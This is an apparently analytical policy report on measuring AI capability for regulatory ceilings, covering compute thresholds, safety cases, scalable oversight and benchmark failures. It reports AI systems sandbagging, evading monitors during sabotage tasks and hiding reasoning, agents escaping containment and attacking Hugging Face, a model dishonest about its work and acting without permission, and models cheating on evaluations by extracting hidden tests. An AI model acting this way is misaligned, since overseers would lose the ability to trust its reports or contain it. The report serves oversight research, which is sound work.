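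Compute, or computing power, has two advantages as a measure of capability. A company can calculate the total before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, so a regulator could act before the model exists. A model also cannot lower the figure by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

Like Aguirre's proposed cap, though, these thresholds loosen as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a cap fixed at 10²⁶ would after three years allow models as capable as those that needed about 27 times that much compute when legislators set the cap. To hold capability constant, legislators would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²⁴ over those three years. That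 is below the European threshold, and the rule would then cover many more developers.

One remedy is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, calls for dangerous-capability tests whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company that bought no more chips would reach the fourfold threshold in about 15 months. But the adjustment requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, so regulators lose much of the simplicity that made compute an attractive measure.

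Tracking training compute alone can miss an acceleration in capability. METR found that Anthropic's models recently began to improve nearly twice as fast, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's compute totals alone would have suggested that it was continuing at its usual pace.

The AI Futures Project would limit how companies divide their compute instead of how much each model uses. In its example, companies must use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. This would slow capability research directly, but by the project's analysis, most of the extra time would come at relatively low capability levels, when it is least valuable.

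Restricting one model may also just shift the work to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by a further 59% in the following week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

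### Dangerous-capability thresholds

Company frameworks define capability levels by the harm a model could cause. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

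Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping to make novel weapons that could do far more damage. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" are the points at which a model without extra protection might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels.

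All three companies also have thresholds for AI R&D, and they set them at different heights:

| Company and threshold | What a model must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025 version) | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level (February 2025 version) | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate |
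| Anthropic | Speed up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and keep that up |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025 version) | Automate AI R&D fully, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Evaluators cannot test most of these capabilities directly, for example by letting a model build a weapon. Under METR's template, they choose easier tasks that a model would have to manage before it could do the dangerous one. They then try hard to make it succeed, with extra training, the best available tools and several copies working together. If the model still fails, they can rule out the dangerous capability. If it succeeds, the company must add safeguards or stop development. METR gives reference scores, such as the 38.4% that an average expert gets on a test of finding errors in biological laboratory protocols, but each company sets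 its own cut-off.

This method worked well while models failed the easier tasks. Once a model passes them, the company can no longer rule out the capability, and somebody has to judge whether the model has it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's model Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and OpenAI tightened its security before reaching a final answer. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. A cautious framework should encourage this kind of early response. But OpenAI had written the definition, chosen the tests and made the decision itself, and no law required an outside body to agree. If a capability ceiling used the same definition, a company that found its model just below Critical would be giving itself permission to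 continue.

Such thresholds still have an advantage over ECI and compute because they link capability to a particular harm. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, that harm is mostly misuse by people. The AI R&D thresholds matter most for loss of control, because a model that does AI R&D could tamper with its successor's training.

### Measuring AI R&D automation

Anthropic's threshold is the only one of these that outsiders have checked in depth. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its models had not reached the threshold. Anthropic then invited METR to check, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the process behind an intelligence explosion). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be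 surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Whether that crosses the threshold depends on which acceleration counts. Anthropic is at the threshold if all of it counts, but slightly below if only the part caused by AI counts, because 80% of an increase from 1 to 2 gives a factor of 1.8. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and promised the company's own analysis.

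The evidence is weaker on whether AI caused the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR saw internal data that Imas and Garicano did not. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check which view is right.

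Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling of overall speed. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes half as long. The remaining 45% then takes up about nine-tenths of the time, so speeding up the AI-assisted part further would barely help.

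OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on how much research their models do:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: unaided success on research tasks worth 2–4 hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: the same for tasks worth 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| OpenAI: eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 0.5 (May) | 5.7 (October) |
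| Anthropic: share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The Anthropic figure counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. OpenAI's count of days of agent work measures effort, and a company can run thousands of agents without learning much. The success rates are more useful because they concern tasks that researchers wanted done. But OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

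The average also conceals wide variation in success rates between tasks. In the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeed at 79% of assignments that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also gives rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. People still supplied nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models, though some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent.

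OpenAI's High threshold for AI R&D requires a model to help as much as a good mid-career engineer would. When the company asked its staff almost exactly this question, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. A survey this small is weak evidence, but it suggests that frontier models have now passed this threshold.

The success rates can be converted into rough time horizons. If each band of tasks is represented by its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March horizons are 51 minutes and 13 minutes. By this estimate, the agents became much better at long tasks, but the length of task they could complete dependably hardly changed. Each curve is fitted to only two points, so the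 estimates are uncertain, especially the 80% horizons, which lie far outside the bands.

Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, but only after raising the result to allow for vague or impossible assignments and faulty tools, so the exact match is partly luck. He gets nine minutes for Google. The 80% horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. Part of the gap is a difference in baseline, since METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. The remaining factor of three or four is probably because real work is messier than a test.

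METR has tried to measure research ability in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, held in July 2026, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best improved the record by about 1.5%. Those models are older than the ones behind the autumn figures.

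Models' judgement seems to lag further behind. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and training has improved this skill less because nobody can quickly check whether a choice was good.

Success on real research tasks is probably the best guide available for a ceiling meant to prevent loss of control, provided that auditors choose the sample and include work that requires judgement. It can give warning before the pace of progress changes. A measured speed-up is closer to what regulators fear, but they can see it only after several models have arrived early. METR, for example, needed a year of scores to establish that Anthropic's pace had changed in October 2025. Time horizons and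 ECI are better suited to comparing companies, because the companies' own figures do not yet share definitions. OpenAI counts completed assignments and Anthropic counts the share of work that Claude leads, so these figures don't show which company is closer to automating its research.

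## How to judge whether safeguards hold at a given capability

A capability score leaves out the safeguards and the deployment, so it cannot show whether a model's owner can control the model. Suppose two companies run the same model, which attempts something dangerous once in every ten thousand tasks. The careful company's safeguards stop 99% of these attempts, so one task in a million ends badly. The careless company's safeguards stop half, so one task in twenty thousand does.

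To set a capability ceiling based on a score, regulators also need evidence of how well people can oversee and contain a system with that score. Developers can present this evidence in a safety case.

### Four arguments that a system is safe

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for catastrophic AI risk could look like. Under its definition, a developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

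The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including all the copies of the model, the software around them and the people who review their output. Next it lists specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) escaping from the company's servers. This list replaces the vague claim that nothing terrible will happen. The developer then examines each part of the system separately before asking what the parts could do together. Plan A would especially need this last step because it would have enormous numbers of copies working at once.

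Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond:

| Argument | The robber | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | Could not cause the harm even without any restrictions |
| Control | Is in jail | Could not cause the harm under the existing safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Could cause the harm but reliably behaves well |
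| Deference | Is no threat, according to the head of the security firm | Is safe, according to an AI adviser that people have good reason to believe |

Inability arguments rest on the tests of dangerous capabilities that companies already run. To rely on a model's failure in these tests, the developer has to show that the testers brought out its full ability. The usual method is to train the model on human demonstrations of the task, but this may fail if the model would have solved the task differently. The developer must also show that its testers are nearly as inventive as real attackers, and that the model won't pick up the missing skill after release. All of this is easier to believe when the model falls far short of the dangerous capability. For example, GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page, was not going to cause a catastrophe no matter what its testers had overlooked.

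Clymer and colleagues judge that inability arguments provide strong evidence and that developers can make them now, but that they extend poorly to more capable systems. They expect that AI able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would already have some dangerous capabilities. For example, it could probably earn enough money on the internet to pay for more copies of itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also concludes that developers cannot keep relying mainly on inability arguments, and that the alternatives lack well-established methods.

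Nobody could argue that top-expert-dominating AI is too weak to do harm, so the case for a ceiling at that level has to rest on control and trustworthiness. The inability argument already no longer works in cybersecurity, where OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

Control and trustworthiness arguments address different factors in the earlier formula *R* = *m* × *b*. A control argument is meant to show that *b*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is small even if the model is misaligned. Attack teams look for the best strategy available to a misaligned model and check whether the safeguards defeat it. A great advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know the model's goals. It stops working when the model can find strategies that the attack team cannot.

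A trustworthiness argument is a case that *m*, the chance of a serious attempt, is small. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour in many different situations, but real use may differ from all of them. Clymer and colleagues also worry about "black swans", inputs so rare that testers never try them but common enough to turn up among millions of users. They think strong versions of the argument will probably need fundamental advances in research. One version would show that the model isn't just behaving well until it gets a better opportunity. Another would establish whether the model internally represents its own actions as safe.

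Deference arguments don't avoid any of this, because developers must first make a trustworthiness argument for the AI adviser. Plan A would come to depend on deference in its last years, when AIs would produce more research than people could check.

### Oversight across a capability gap

The overseer of a very capable system will often be weaker than the system itself, either a person or an older model that people have reason to trust. Whether control holds then depends on how fast oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

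They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", who tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", who tries to defeat it. Fourteen language models played against one another, although one or two sat out some of the games. Each model received a rating as Guard and another as Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

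*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. Against a Houdini rated 400 points higher, it wins 9% of the time.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to understand the game, rise in a straight line with general capability above some minimum, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. The ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

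They then tested four games that resemble oversight more closely. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points more capable in general than the first Guard:

| Game | What the Guard does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
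| Backdoor Code | Spots programs with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a role-play of five simulated months | 9.4% |

The Debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%.

The slopes of the lines are more informative than these percentages. In Debate, greater general capability helped judges find the truth but didn't help debaters win them over. In Mafia, it helped the villagers more than the killer. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more, because stronger models wrote more hidden functions that worked, although the functions were no harder to detect. In Wargames, it barely helped the escaping AI, yet the estimated success rate for oversight is the lowest of the four games, so the game itself must favour the escapee when the monitor is weak.

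Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Their formula shows that splitting a capability gap into steps can help if the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent, but not if the two are evenly matched. Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 91% of the time, and both roles gain one rating point per point of general capability. Over a total gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%. If the game is even between equals, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

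The number of steps also matters over a long programme. If each handover to a new generation carried a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would drop below half at the seventh handover. At 1%, that would take 69 handovers.

A regulator can learn very little about real systems from the percentages in the table. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart, and the estimates at 400 points depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. This makes a large difference in Backdoor Code, where the extended lines give the reviewers a 10% chance of winning, even though the strongest attackers in the experiment won only about half their games against the weakest reviewers.

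The games also differ from real oversight in ways that make the overseer's task easier in some respects and harder in others. The researchers told the models to deceive, whereas a misaligned system would have learned to do it in training. Many of the hidden functions were obvious to humans. An AI that invents a clever escape in a role-play might be unable to carry it out in reality, and another language model narrated the role-play and decided whether the AI had escaped. The researchers tested only single steps, but in practice an overseer's mistake in one step could weaken all the later ones.

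A regulator could still use the method to measure how often a company's actual safeguards, run by an overseer of known capability, stop attempts by stronger and stronger models. It would then set the ceiling at the largest capability gap at which the safeguards' success rate still met the agreed bound. Engels and colleagues similarly suggest that realistic versions of their games could be used to estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. The Guard would need a large advantage. By the Elo formula, it must be rated about 800 points above the Houdini to win 99% of games, and about 2,400 points above to lose only one in a million.

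### How much a clean record can prove

Testing for such low failure rates takes a great many trials. If testers attack a safeguard *n* times, independently, and it never fails, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
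|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Three million one-hour trials would take one copy of a model about 340 years, but ten thousand copies could finish them in less than two weeks, so a well-funded company can run that many. Making the trials independent and similar to real use is much harder. Three million variations on the same few hundred tasks provide far less information than three million independent trials would. A misaligned model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass every trial and still misbehave at its first real opportunity.

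OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work for long periods on difficult problems. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests from these failures and concluded that tests should match real tasks in type and length. This is sensible, but it means the best tests become available only after something has gone wrong.

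The 3/*n* rule limits the failure rate only for attacks like the ones in the test. A stronger model may choose a different attack, which might succeed even if the safeguards resisted millions of attempts by weaker attackers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its strongest models continually attack its containment from inside. This is better than relying on human testers alone, but it gives less assurance about a new model that is more capable than any of the attackers.

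Developers can reduce the number of trials needed by combining safeguards. If monitoring misses one attempt in a thousand, and containment independently fails to stop one in a thousand, both fail once in a million attempts. Testers could check each safeguard with about 3,000 trials instead of testing the combination three million times. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of the attempts that get past monitoring also get through containment, the combined failure rate is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. A model capable of defeating one safeguard is probably more likely than average to defeat another, so a safety case that multiplies the failure rates needs direct evidence of how often the safeguards fail together.

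### Harder-to-read reasoning

Monitoring is central to most current control arguments. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments for practicality, strength and scalability, and monitoring and the use of reasoning that a model has to write out were among the top three. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes this in its chain of thought (its written reasoning).

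Researchers knew that this source of evidence might not last. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than previous models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease". Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information. It is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains, scoring 60.9% compared with Sol's 16.1%, according to the trade publication Forkast.

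*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested monitorability in ordinary and adversarial conditions. The testers did nothing to change the signals that reached the monitors in ordinary conditions, but gave the model an incentive to evade the monitors in adversarial ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and that it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers from this that the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

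The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This strengthens the case for trusting the model, and OpenAI regards the overall result as an improvement even though the case for being able to catch misbehaviour became weaker.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to check, because the two findings are connected. A flag appears only when a monitor detects something. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks, and the monitors detected 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. The number of flags would halve although behaviour had not improved. Nothing suggests that detection fell this far in ordinary use, and Astra behaved better in other tests OpenAI ran. Still, before a company uses falling flag counts as evidence of trustworthiness,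 it should show that its monitors catch as large a share of misbehaviour as before.

Astra's looped transformer may be part of the reason for concern. It passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely unreadable. Kokotajlo, who had imagined companies facing much the same choice between efficiency and readability under Plan A, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

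The maximum controllable level of capability can fall from one model design to the next. If a safety case for Sol depended on monitors that read its reasoning, the same monitors would justify a lower ceiling for a model like Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, reading a model's reasoning will very probably be inadequate for what companies now use it for.

### Safety cases for models in training

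A model can cause harm before anyone decides to deploy it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI has since begun to write safety cases for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the company's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, which combine alignment training, containment and monitoring.

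Some of the guidelines protect the evidence used to judge safeguards, as well as the public. Developers should keep a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and track whether models recognise tests. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

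In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI explains that it relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees and customers use a model, it needs wider access to be useful, so safety has to depend more on alignment. For AI that does research by itself, as Plan A intends, control would therefore weaken when the work became most valuable.

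OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that this was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the system after the attack, so recognising that attack was an easy test.

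An unplanned incident on 20 September is more convincing evidence. An OpenAI model in training found a faulty network setting and reached the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and that a newer control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. Eighteen minutes is fast for a human organisation, but a system that thinks much faster than people could do a lot in that time. A safety case also needs to establish how many breaches the monitors may have missed, which one detected breach does not show.

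Trustworthiness also suffered a setback that same month, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. He doubts OpenAI's safety-case proposal would be enough, but thinks implementing it fully would put the company far ahead of current practice. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups now assessing OpenAI's models, will examine whether training rewarded attempts to subvert oversight and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.

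The cancellation shows that *m* can rise from one model to the next, even when the developer is trying to lower it. Two weeks before the news broke, OpenAI had written that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A regulator could not have relied on its predecessor's record to approve GPT-6.1 Astra. Each new model needs its own evidence of trustworthiness, even if it scores no higher than a model regulators have already accepted.

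## How measurements go wrong

If every new model needs fresh evidence, regulators will depend on the tests that produce it. A test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Regulators cannot assume these errors cancel out, because they cannot tell from the final score how large either one was.

### Weak elicitation

A model that passes a fair test can do the task, but one that fails might still succeed with better prompts or tools. A score from a fair test is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, and weak elicitation lowers the estimate.

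ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions, is an unusually clear case. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published scores for two harnesses on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

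| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. A bigger budget would not have exposed the problem, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. Trying a second setting could even have misled an evaluator, because with the Standard harness Astra scored half as much at low effort as at none.

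OpenAI had already traced the cause in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to interpret the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. A regulator with a ceiling of 30% would have approved Sol on the first result and rejected the same model on the second.

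The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. A capability ceiling concerns what a model can do when it is well equipped, so Astra's 99.9% is the relevant figure for estimating one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, mixed scores from different harnesses by comparing that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

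The best remedy is to try several harnesses, including the developer's own, and use the highest score. This depends on the developer's help. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the settings that raised Sol's score, but under a capability ceiling it would have a reason not to.

Evaluators also cannot test a model with tools that nobody has invented yet. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. If a user finds a better tool setup months after a model's approval, the model becomes more capable without any new training. Regulators can repeat their tests, but discovering the increase late is useful only if the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model.

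### Cheating and other scoring choices

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

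| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace of one doubling every four months.

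METR's usual rule of counting attempts that exploit a shortcut as failures probably lowers the estimate, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Counting the attempts as successes exaggerates Sol's programming skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The usual rule also gives a lower capability score to a model that breaks through a test's defences, although this is one of the skills that regulators most need to measure.

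METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested this. That was reasonable in June, but a regulator who relies on the trend whenever a test fails will miss the first model that departs from it.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by setting the scoring rule in advance, closing each loophole they find and running the task again. They should also record successful exploits as evidence of a separate skill. But they can only close loopholes they know about, and an unnoticed cheat is scored as an honest success and raises the estimate.

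More ordinary statistical choices matter less. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or five to six weeks of progress. However, in a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so its upper and lower parts cannot move separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve may flatten and the 80% horizon may fall. A company could then bring its model under a legal ceiling on the 80% horizon by making the model more capable.

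### Too few hard tests

A test cannot measure capability much beyond its hardest questions. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a skilled human 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

If a model completes three of those five tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on all tasks of that length runs from about 15% to 95%. METR's repeated runs of each task do little to narrow the interval, because they provide little information about other tasks.

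With so few tasks, chance can push the estimate up or down. Once a model solves nearly every task, the error is an underestimate, because evaluators can only say that the model's ability is at least as high as the hardest tasks require. They can't tell whether it is slightly higher or much higher.

Adding harder tasks makes the estimates less uncertain. In January METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR reported that the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. At four months per doubling, the possible underestimate shrank from about eight and a half months of progress to about five.

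Most of the long tasks have only estimates of how long they take humans, as do the much longer ones that METR added in November, according to Newsroom America. If people tend to overestimate these times, the measured horizons will be too long.

A company can also train for a small set of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored. The topics were public, so a company could have trained its model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, and raised the model's score more than its general ability. Private tasks partly solve this, provided the company keeps no record of its model's attempts at them.

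Even a large private test may be unlike real work. According to METR's January post, this is hard to fix because companies can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so evaluators who want a fair test have to build more realistic tasks than the companies' own training teams do. This may help explain the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real research. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

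### Faulty tests

Test writers also make mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

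Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly the same. The errors had therefore made models look weaker, as happens when a correct answer is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. The stable ranking reassures a customer choosing between two models, but it doesn't help a regulator with a fixed limit, because every model could have been above the limit while its uncorrected score was below it.

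Audits of two programming benchmarks found some errors that understate models' capability and others that overstate it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The best score on it rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown in progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that honestly solved all the others would score only about 84%. Much of the apparent slowdown may have occurred because models had few fair problems left to solve.

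Contamination, where a model has seen test material in training, raised scores. OpenAI examined one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which contained a requirement missing from the problem.

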